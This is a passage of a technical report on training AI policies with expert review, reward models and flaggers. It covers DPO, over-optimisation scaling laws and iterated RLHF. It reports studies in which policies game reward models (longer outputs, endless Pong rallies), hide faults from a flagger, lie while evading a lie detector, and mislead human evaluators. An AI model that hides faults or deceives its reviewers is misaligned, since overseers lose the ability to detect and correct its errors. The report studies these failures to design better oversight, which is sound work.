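To train the policy directly, developers can *fine-tune* it on corrected versions, which means continuing its training on those examples. If they have comparisons, they can use *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Let y⁺ be the output the expert preferred and y⁻ the other one. Let π be the probability that the policy gives an output, and π₀ the probability from a fixed copy of the policy saved before training. DPO adjusts the policy to reduce

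−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, and β controls how closely the policy stays to the saved copy. Before training, the bracket is zero and σ is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the other, the bracket is ln 4, and with β = 1, σ rises to 80%. Only the difference between the two terms matters, so the loss can also fall when both outputs become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further.

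The alternative is to train a reward model. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of their policy's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest. However, a verdict that improves the reward model may not improve the policy, because reinforcement learning may not make full use of a better reward model. For this reason, *ActiveDPO* (2025) argues for choosing training data by its effect on the policy itself. It also reports that different language models benefit from different data, so verdicts collected for one policy may suit its successor less well.

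The flagger and the reward model need different strengths. A flagger has to separate rare bad outputs from all the others, but it doesn't need to tell a good solution from an excellent one. A reward model does, because training depends on how it ranks several attempts at the same task. The flagger can also raise many false alarms, because experts review and clear them, whereas a reward model with as many false alarms would penalise good work throughout training.

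If the company trains the reward model and the flagger on the same verdicts, they may make the same mistakes. A policy that learns to score well on the reward model could then produce faults that the flagger also misses, even if the company follows Shah and colleagues' advice to keep the monitor's signal out of training. The company can partly address this by reserving the verdicts from some random audits for testing and training no model on them.

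### Early work with comparisons

The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes at the same time. The policy practises a task, people compare short clips of its behaviour, and a program refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors usually chose between two of them in three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, the policy nearly matched, on eight simulated robot tasks, one trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which the researchers had no ready-made reward.

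To choose which clips people should compare, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as people would judge and kept the pairs on which the models disagreed most. If the models give one clip a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of being preferred, another comparison should be informative, whereas if all three give it 50%, the two clips may be equally good.

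In some tasks, choosing comparisons by how much the reward predictors disagreed gave worse results than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues call disagreement a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each comparison would be.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly because the reward model then captured only part of what people wanted, and training on that part produced strange behaviour. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the policy's behaviour changed.

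### Early work with blocked actions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used human review both to block catastrophic actions and to train the policy in three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame, blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe, and substituted a safe one. The policy also received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking.

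Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined some. In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it meant shooting one's own defensive barriers. The method prevented every catastrophe in both games. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the method cut the catastrophe rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 50. Without oversight, the policy caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games.

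Saunders and colleagues also tested penalties without blocking. The policy learned to avoid most catastrophes but still caused some. In Pong, they traced this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training erases something a model learned earlier. Even after the policy had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers stopped updating the policy, its attempts at forbidden moves fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode. A Blocker could still prevent catastrophes when the policy forgot to avoid them.

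In Road Runner, an early version of the Blocker failed after 16 million frames because the policy found a kind of catastrophe that earned extra points and that the Blocker didn't recognise. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training examples and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Rechecking old verdicts can therefore be a good use of expert time, at least when the set is small and the mistakes are clear.

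They also give a formula for the human time needed to train a Blocker:

time = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per label, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations a person has to label for each catastrophe. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. After the policy had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000, and the same training set would have taken 110 days.

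Flagging reduces the expert time needed to collect bad outputs for training. Suppose 1 in 10,000 code changes is bad and each review takes 20 minutes. Experts who review changes at random would need about 400,000 hours to collect 120 bad ones. If flagging raises the share of bad changes they see to 1 in 5, they would need about 200 hours. But a training set built from flagged changes will lack the faults that the flagger misses.

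### Early work with failures made to order

A company can pay people to produce rare failures instead of waiting for them to happen. In *adversarial training*, developers look for inputs that a model handles badly and train it on those. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to a classifier that reads a short story excerpt and a proposed next sentence, and rejects the sentence if it introduces an injury. In this report's terms, the classifier is a flagger that blocks outputs automatically.

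Contractors wrote passages that the classifier accepted even though they contained an injury. The researchers added these passages and automatic paraphrases of them to the training set, and later gave the contractors a tool that suggested wording changes. Training on the results roughly doubled the time it took to find another failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

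The miss rate on ordinary passages did not measurably change. The original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, and the later versions missed 2 or 3. All versions also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, because the researchers had set a very strict threshold. This was acceptable because the story generator could write another sentence. A software company that rejected a quarter of good code changes would lose much more for the same reliability.

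The contractors' failures were often borderline cases, such as a sentence that only implies an earlier death. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found failures with more direct injuries. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that training needs a wider variety of strong attacks. For expert review, this suggests paying people for the seriousness as well as the number of faults they produce.

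### Training, stopping and asking the expert again

Ye and Benton designed their method for the case that Shlegeris considers central, in which experts could judge any single output but not all of them. It repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores.
2. Stop before or soon after *over-optimisation* begins, the point past which a higher predicted reward no longer means better work.
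3. Have the expert criticise and score a new batch of the policy's outputs.
4. Update the reward model with these verdicts and resume training.

They tested it on two tasks that no program can grade. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to plan the best first experiment for a proposed AI alignment research project, and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert. The reward model began as a copy of the policy with instructions to grade.

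To find out how much improvement was possible, the researchers also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 verdicts. The average score rose by 39 points out of 100 for stories and by 18 points for plans. The *performance gap recovered* is the share of this rise that a method achieves with fewer verdicts.

| Source of the reward | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, plans |
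|---|---|---|
| Reward model with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Reward model with rubrics in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer verdicts | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on fewer verdicts | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on more verdicts | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The *rubrics* in the second row are detailed marking instructions that the expert model wrote after comparing its own grades with the reward model's. They helped with stories but made no difference for plans. Nearly all the improvement came from the first rubric rather than later revisions.

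Each rubric drew on only 10 graded outputs. In the story task, the researchers used another 800 verdicts to compare 20 candidate rubrics, and 100 more each time they checked whether the expert's score had started to fall. Most of the expert's work therefore went into testing the reward model rather than training it. A company that plans only for the verdicts it trains on could badly underestimate how many it needs.

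Fine-tuning worked much better but needed a large first batch. With too few verdicts, it made the reward model agree with the expert less than before. The smallest successful version for stories used 3,000 verdicts at the start and 1,500 for each update. If a human expert took 20 minutes over each verdict, the first batch would take 1,000 hours and each update 500. That is far less work than 100,000 verdicts would take, but a company with a few specialists still couldn't do it for every task.

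The later verdicts were needed to recover the whole gap. When Ye and Benton restarted story training from the original policy, the reward models from the second and third rounds recovered it, but the first-round model, which had learned only from the original policy's stories, did not. All three matched the expert's verdicts about equally well on stories like those of the original policy, but the later two matched them better on stories from several hundred steps into training. This is consistent with the 2017 result in Pong, where comparisons collected only at the start led the policy to learn the wrong behavior.

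### Scores without criticism

Some of the story experiments tested how much the written criticism contributed. One reward model learned to predict the expert's scores directly, without the criticism. It was trained on as many verdicts as the largest fine-tuning run, but over-optimisation began within 200 training steps of every update. The model that learned to reproduce the expert's full reasoning stayed useful for much longer.

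In another test, a reward model trained on the criticism alone did as well as one trained on both the criticism and the scores, recovering about 80% of the gap. This is useful for expert review because people often find it easier to say what is wrong with an output than to score outputs consistently.

Criticism may help because it limits what the reward model can learn by mistake. If good stories in the training set tend to be long, a reward model trained only on scores can predict them partly from length, and the policy can then earn reward by writing more. A criticism that praises the dialogue does not support that shortcut. However, the score-only model gave its score directly, while the other models wrote an assessment first. Some of the difference may come from this extra reasoning at grading time rather than from the information in the criticism.

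### When agreement with the expert predicts improvement

Ye and Benton derive a formula for whether training on a reward model will raise the expert's score. For one task, let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces output y, and R(y) the expert's score for it. The expected expert score is J = Σ π(y)R(y). Let A(y), the *advantage*, be the reward model's score for y minus its average score for that task. A small training step changes π(y) by about ηπ(y)A(y), where η is the size of the step, so

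ΔJ ≈ η Σ π(y)A(y)R(y).

The sum is the average of A × R over the policy's outputs. Since A averages zero, the sum is positive when the reward model's scores correlate positively with the expert's.

For example, the policy might be equally likely to write any of four stories, which the expert scores at 40, 50, 60 and 70. The reward model gives them advantages of −10, +10, −10 and +10. The average of A × R is (−400 + 500 − 600 + 700) / 4 = 50. If η is 0.01, the four probabilities change from 25% each to 22.5%, 27.5%, 22.5% and 27.5%. The expected score rises from 55 to 55.5, even though the reward model wrongly ranks the second story above the third.

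In practice, the formula nearly always predicted improvement, even when the expert's score was falling. One reason may be that quality can collapse much faster than it rises, for example when the policy starts writing incoherent or extremely long stories. The formula also covers only a small step, and agreement measured on current outputs may not hold for those the policy produces several hundred steps later.

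Agreement was more useful for choosing between reward models made in the same way, since those that agreed better with the expert usually led to better policies. Measuring it precisely took on the order of 1,000 verdicts. A company could use agreement to reject a poor reward model before training, but would still need experts to review new outputs as training went on.

The study's biggest limitation is that a stronger language model stood in for the human expert. The model could write tens of thousands of long criticisms without tiring. Its judgment was also correct by definition, because the researchers used it to measure the results, so the study can't measure the harm from wrong verdicts. In the planning task, the expert and the reward model came from the same developer, which may have made the expert's judgment easier to teach to the reward model. The study covered only two tasks, with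 one or two training runs for each method, and both tasks measured average quality, not rare and dangerous faults.

### Does it matter which outputs the experts judge?

Ye and Benton also compared three ways of choosing the graded outputs that go into the reward model's prompt: choosing at random, choosing outputs whose scores varied widely when the reward model graded them repeatedly, and choosing outputs on which the reward model and the expert disagreed. Neither targeted method made the reward model agree with the expert more than random choice did. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same outputs than it did on average between selection methods.

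This narrow test provides little evidence about a flagger that picks 500 outputs from a million. The researchers chose a handful of examples from a pool of about 100, and they didn't compare selection methods for fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning gave the best results. Selecting by disagreement also requires the expert to judge the whole pool first, so it couldn't have saved expert time.

A larger comparison, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also favours random selection. It used DPO to train small language models on fresh pairs of the policy's own answers. The targeted method chose the prompts where the policy was most uncertain what to write, then pairs of answers with a large gap in predicted reward. Targeted selection had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Its one clear benefit was stability in the weakest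 setting. With one judge, random selection cut Gemma-2B's general ability by an average of 9.6 percentage points, mainly because some runs collapsed, while targeted selection left it unchanged. The study used AI judges, models of up to 7 billion parameters and only one targeted method.

Selection did help in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which also chose pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Its two selection methods matched or beat earlier ways of building such datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. They also did better than choosing the pairs about which the reward model was most uncertain. A language model again supplied the labels.

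Both studies favoured large gaps, so their results probably differ because of the answers available. Oh and colleagues chose among answers from one policy, which tend to resemble each other. Melikidze and colleagues chose among answers from 30 models of very different ability, so there was more to gain from choosing well. Expert review may be closer to the second case when only a few outputs contain serious faults.

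*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains from targeted human labels. GPT-4o first chooses the better answer in every pair in a dataset. A reward model trained on these choices then scores both answers in each pair. If the chosen answer scores much higher, GPT-4o was probably right. If the scores are close, or the rejected answer scores higher, the choice is doubtful. People relabel some of the doubtful pairs, then the researchers train a new reward model and repeat the process.

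On a dataset of chatbot replies, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy on separate test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. At 6%, the gain per label was 15.9 times as large as with random selection for replies and 5.3 times as large for summaries. Policies trained on the results also did slightly better than those trained entirely on human labels. For replies, they beat the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for full human labelling and 52.5% for random selection.

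Besides choosing the right pairs, Xu and colleagues repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out many of the doubtful AI labels. In a test with a weaker AI labeller, they removed the repetition and the filtering but kept the targeted selection. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

| Version | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before any human labels | 75.0% | 74.7% |
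| Targeted labels only | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Targeted selection alone therefore achieved almost nothing. Relabelling 6% of the pairs can directly correct at most 6% of the labels. Most of the gain has to come from how the reward model generalizes to the other pairs, and thousands of wrong AI labels can outweigh the human ones. The random-selection baseline mixed human labels with the AI's without repeating the human labels or removing any of the AI's, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the gain came from choosing the right pairs.

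The study used existing human labels from the two datasets but altered some of them. The researchers trained a reward model on all the labels, reversed the 20% to 25% it disagreed with, and treated the result as the truth. They did this to remove human mistakes, and the altered labels did produce better policies. But the reversals may also have made the labels easier for another reward model to learn than real expert judgments would be.

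These differences explain much of the conflict with the null results. In *RLTHF*, every pair already had a label, about a quarter of the labels were wrong, and the selection aimed to find those errors. Ye and Benton had no such labels to correct. They were choosing a few examples to illustrate the expert's taste, and a random sample may do that just as well. Expert review can resemble either case. If the company trains on automatic scores for unreviewed outputs, experts should look for scores that are probably wrong, and the company should drop doubtful scores that nobody has time to check. If it trains only on expert verdicts, the evidence that more elaborate selection beats random selection is weak.

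### Training only on the worst outputs

A company that reviews only flagged outputs might train the policy on only those outputs, or even on only the rejected ones. A rejection marks an output as bad without providing a better one. Suppose that for some task, the policy writes a good solution 60% of the time, a solution with fault A 10% of the time and one with fault B 30% of the time, and the flagger catches only fault A. If training removes fault A and the other probabilities grow in proportion, the policy will improve overall, writing a good solution 67% of the time, but fault B will also become more common, at 33%.

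Many reinforcement learning methods, including the one Ye and Benton used, compare each output with other attempts at the same task. If all the attempts fail, pass-or-fail verdicts give them all an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing. If they instead receive scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the average is 25, so training makes the attempt that scored 40 more likely even though an expert would reject it. This can be a useful step towards better work, but the policy still hasn't seen an acceptable solution.

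The policy may also learn to avoid a whole kind of task. If 90% of the rejected changes handle passwords, the policy can reduce rejections by handling passwords safely or by not touching them, and training on rejections alone doesn't favour handling them safely. The policy could end up avoiding faults without getting much done, as in the endless rallies in Pong. Training on accepted outputs from the same queue helps to prevent this. In the queue where 1 in 5 outputs is bad, the other four are good outputs that looked suspicious, and both the policy and the flagger can learn from them where the boundary between good and bad lies.

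It also matters to include ordinary outputs in the training data. In the injury experiment, Ziegler and colleagues kept the training set the same size and replaced some ordinary passages with failures that people had produced on purpose and paraphrases of those failures. These eventually made up about 11% of the set. This small share may be one reason the classifier became harder to fool without getting worse on ordinary passages, although the study didn't test other proportions. A company that trains only on flagged outputs also has to correct for how it selected them, for instance by using the weights described for random audits.

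The worst outputs are probably most useful when the company pairs each one with a corrected version, or with a better attempt at the same task that an expert has also checked. The gains in *ActiveUltraFeedback* came from pairs like these, with a large difference in quality. But if the difference is very large, the policy may learn only the obvious lesson. It probably won't learn to check who owns an invoice by comparing working code with code that doesn't run. For subtle faults, it should learn more from a small correction by the expert.

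When a policy stops making a mistake, it also stops producing new examples of that mistake to train on. The Atari policy trained by Saunders and colleagues kept returning to forbidden moves when this happened. The company should therefore keep old rejected changes and their corrections in the training data for the policy, the reward model and the flagger, even after the mistake seems to have disappeared.

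## What repeated training does to the reward signal

A reward model learns from verdicts on the policy's current outputs. Training then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score outputs unlike those it learned from. If it scores some of them too high, further training makes the policy produce more of them.

The true reward is the score a careful expert with enough time would give. *Over-optimisation* begins when further training lowers the true reward while still raising the predicted reward. Before that point, the predicted reward may overstate the improvement, but the work is still getting better.

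### Noise, over-optimisation and deception

Random errors in verdicts can't produce over-optimisation by themselves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show this for a reward model whose predictions equal the true reward plus unrelated noise that averages zero. If both follow bell curves, outputs with predicted reward x have an average true reward of

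μ + (x − μ) × V / (V + N),

where μ is the average true reward, V is the variance of the true reward and N is the variance of the noise. If V and N are equal, an output that the model places 10 points above average is really only 5 points above it. Noise therefore makes training disappointing, but outputs with higher predictions are still better on average.

The true reward usually falls only when the reward model is systematically wrong. With the length shortcut described earlier, for example, the policy earns reward by writing ever longer answers, well past the point where added length improves them. Gao and colleagues think failures of this kind, on outputs outside the training data, cause most of the decline.

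A policy can over-optimise a reward signal without trying to mislead whoever scores its outputs, because reinforcement learning makes any high-scoring output more likely, whatever the reason for the score. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warn that their results may not hold for models that can.

### The curves of 2022

Measuring over-optimisation with human verdicts would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then trained a policy on the smaller models' scores. They treated the large model's score as the true reward.

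The researchers measured how far the policy had moved by its *KL divergence* from the initial policy. This is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained policy's outputs, with π for the trained policy and π₀ for the initial one, as in the DPO formula. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward after reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

R is the gain over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the true reward. The number α describes how quickly the reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d, so the reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

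The table uses invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, and a predicted reward of 0.7d.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 144 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 625 | 17.5 | −1.1 |

A company that saw only the predicted reward would think training was going well throughout, even though by d = 20 the policy would be no better than when it started.

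Developers can also optimise without training the policy by drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward. The curve for this method is d(α − βd), and the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

More data generally raised the true reward, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but it over-optimised by about the same amount.

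### What later work confirmed and changed

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. The rise and fall of the true reward is therefore better established than the exact formula.

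Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of verdicts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model with M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, they prove that the average gain is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the task at hand. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Even a perfect judge could do no better than pick the best of these, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

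The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter model to give the verdicts and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward closely followed √(ln M). M and √M fit far worse, although ln M fit almost as well as √(ln M) for the smallest reward model. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises it by only about 25%.

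This suggests that a company can't avoid over-optimisation just by collecting more verdicts of the same kind. But the proof assumes that whoever chooses which answers to compare knows nothing about their quality, while a flagger is supposed to provide that information. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

### Fewer flags, or faults that are harder to see

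A company may be tempted to treat a flag as a penalty and train the policy to get fewer of them. If q is the share of outputs that are bad, s the share of bad outputs that the flagger catches, and a the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, the flag rate is

qs + (1 − q)a.

Training can lower this number by making faults rarer (lower q) or harder to see (lower s). Suppose a policy produces 10,000 outputs and the company trains it in two different ways, producing policies A and B.

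| | Before training | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| Bad outputs flagged | 400 | 80 | 84 |
| Good outputs flagged | 95 | 99 | 95 |
| Total flags | 495 | 179 | 179 |
| Bad outputs not flagged | 100 | 20 | 416 |

Policy A has a fifth as many faults as before, while policy B has just as many but hides most of them from the flagger. Both get 179 flags, so the flag count doesn't distinguish them. Expert review of the flagged outputs doesn't help tell them apart either, since experts would find that 45% of A's and 47% of B's are bad. Planted errors copied from old faults could also be misleading, because the flagger may still catch those as often as before.

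Random audits would distinguish the two policies. In a sample of 300 unflagged outputs from each, experts should find about 13 bad ones from policy B and probably no more than one from policy A. This assumes that the experts recognise the faults, but faults that have become harder for the flagger to detect may also have become harder for people to detect.

The danger remains even if the company never uses the flagger's score as a reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) simulated a scheme much like expert review, with a lie detector as the flagger. When inexpensive reviewers didn't notice a lie, they preferred it to the truth. Whenever the detector flagged an answer, an expensive reviewer checked it. The policy then trained on the verdicts, with a reward of 1 for an honest answer, 2 for an undetected lie and −1 for a detected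 lie.

With these rewards, the inspection-game formula implies that lying increases the average reward only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. The detectors caught from about 35% to nearly all of them, depending on how many false alarms the researchers allowed. Even so, some policies ended up lying in more than 85% of their answers and evading the detector. The formula uses a fixed catch rate, but training can lower that rate.

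Other runs produced honest policies when the detector was accurate enough or when the researchers kept the policy close enough to its starting point. Policies trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers and so explores less, lied in under 25% of answers at realistic catch rates. Cundy and Gleave also found that if the policy doesn't adapt to the detector, sending flagged answers to the expensive reviewer takes fewer expert labels than choosing answers at random. Flagging can therefore save expert time but still fail once training starts to affect the catch rate. The study used models of up to 8 billion parameters and simulated reviewers, and it tested only lies that contradicted information in the prompt.

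### When people approve more wrong answers

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the source of the verdicts was correct by definition. Real reviewers make mistakes, and a policy can also learn to benefit from those. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches policies to do this.

The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model's reward came either from a model trained on human verdicts for this task or from one trained on general chatbot preferences. The second model's reward came from two simple tests, chosen to imitate how people check code. They then hired 35 people to judge answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge programs. The evaluators had three minutes per answer and ten per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't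 know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

Training barely improved correctness, but people approved more of the outputs. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
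| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than if they had chosen between the two possible answers at random. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the outputs from after training, so they weren't making less effort. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, the model improved and misled people far less often.

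Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on how widely these results apply. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the passages at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still earn reward for answers that sounded convincing.

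Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model and giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it stayed at about 50%. They then reran the newer model with the shortened passages and again withheld the passage from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on access to the full text. Even with these restrictions, accuracy no longer fell as the predicted reward rose.

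The critics reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder form of the same problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short. In a discussion of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the truncation explained most of the effect on programs.

The original researchers reply there that many companies shorten inputs to save compute, and that they withheld the passage to imitate reviewers who have no time to read long sources. The result is therefore narrower, but still relevant to expert review. If a reviewer has 20 minutes for a code change that takes two hours to understand, the verdict will depend partly on how sound the change looks. The company should at least give the policy and the reward model the material needed to tell correct outputs from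 incorrect ones.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that training can raise approval while making answers less honest. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a test involving shopping advice, it increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims.

### Fresh verdicts on current outputs

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting verdicts as the policy changes, as in Ye and Benton's update cycle. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance d with an equally good new reward model. The true reward is then

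R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

On these assumptions, four rounds can gain four times as much as one. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found smaller benefits in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, where they ran four rounds with small models and simulated verdicts on 1,000 instructions per round. Later rounds avoided the collapse in true reward seen in the first, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

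The best results came from training the reward model on all verdicts so far and restarting the policy from its original version each round. This takes more compute, because every round repeats the policy's training and the reward model's training set keeps growing. Continuing from the latest policy avoids repeating that training, but Wolf and colleagues found that badly over-optimised policies often failed to recover. A company should therefore keep earlier versions of its policy.

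New verdicts don't help if reviewers keep making the same mistake. The company then needs better verdicts, for example from longer reviews or from a debate in which a second model argues against the output. It can also wait to see the output's results. In the human study in *RLHS* (2025), people rated a shopping assistant immediately and again after learning more about what they had bought, then decided whether to keep the purchase. The assistant trained on immediate ratings scored slightly higher on immediate satisfaction, but that doesn't show that its advice turned out better. A software company could likewise revise a verdict when a code change later causes an incident, but that might take months, and the policy would keep training on the wrong verdict until then.

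### Limits on how far the policy moves

Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early, and didn't produce a better policy at any given KL divergence, although they caution that the result may depend on their settings. The penalty requires no expert time, but it limits good changes as well as bad ones.

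It also offers little protection against rare faults. Suppose the initial policy puts a security hole in 1 of 10,000 code changes, the trained policy puts one in 1 of 100, and nothing else about their outputs differs. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036.

In the earlier table, the true reward peaked at a KL divergence of 55. A KL limit near that level would easily allow security holes to become 100 times as common.

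### A flagger kept out of training

A company can keep a second flagger out of training and use it only to test the finished policy. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains why this can work when training against the same flagger would not. Suppose developers have 100 ideas for training a model, of which 10 would produce a well-behaved one. A test passes 90% of well-behaved models and 10% of the others, so 9 of each kind pass. If the developers try ideas at random until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being well-behaved.

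If they instead train each model to pass, and the models can easily learn to pass without behaving well, nearly all of them will pass. The chance that a passing model is well-behaved then falls back to about 10%.

The drawback of keeping the test separate is that only 18 of the 100 models pass, so the developers need between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that does. The method also depends on having some ideas that work. If only 1% of models are well-behaved and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a passing model has only about a 2% chance of being well-behaved. A commenter adds that the ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less.

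*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, argues that some signals are more useful for training and others are more useful when held back. For expert review, a sensible division is to train on the experts' verdicts and use the second flagger only for measurement. If the company sends the second flagger's picks to experts and trains on those verdicts, the flagger is no longer separate from training. Repeatedly adjusting the training method until the second flagger finds fewer faults also makes it a weaker test, though more slowly.

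In the example of policies A and B, a second flagger that still caught 60% of faults and wrongly flagged 1% of good outputs would flag 159 of A's outputs and 395 of B's. If it shared the first flagger's weaknesses, that difference could disappear. The company should therefore build the second flagger differently from the first and still check it against random audits.

### Reviewing conflicts between the reward model and the policy

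Experts could also review cases in which the reward model gives a high score to an answer that the policy assigns a low probability, or the reverse. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Targeting Misalignment* that such a conflict means either that one model has learned something the other hasn't or that both lack the relevant knowledge. Training can help in the first case but may do harm in the second, and only outside feedback can distinguish them.

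For each task, they draw several answers from the policy and give each answer y the conflict score

|(r(y) − μᵣ)/σᵣ − (ln π(y) − μ_π)/σ_π|.

Here r(y) is the predicted reward, and the means μ and standard deviations σ put the two terms on the same scale. If an answer's reward is 2 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 1.5 below, the conflict score is 3.5. The method selects tasks on which the two models rank the answers differently and the average conflict score is high.

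Liu and colleagues tested this on harmlessness and helpfulness tasks, using a policy and a reward model that were each trained on only part of the data. Other AI models provided the feedback in place of humans. The table shows results with the strictest selection threshold in each task.

| Extra feedback | Harm score (lower is better) | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random cases | −0.64 | 1.03 |
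| High-conflict cases | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Choosing cases by conflict did better than choosing the same number at random. However, random selection also did much better with fewer cases. At the loosest threshold, which selected more cases, random feedback left the harm score at 2.27. More random feedback shouldn't normally make a policy worse, so something besides the choice of cases probably affected the results. It is therefore hard to say how much expert time the method would save.

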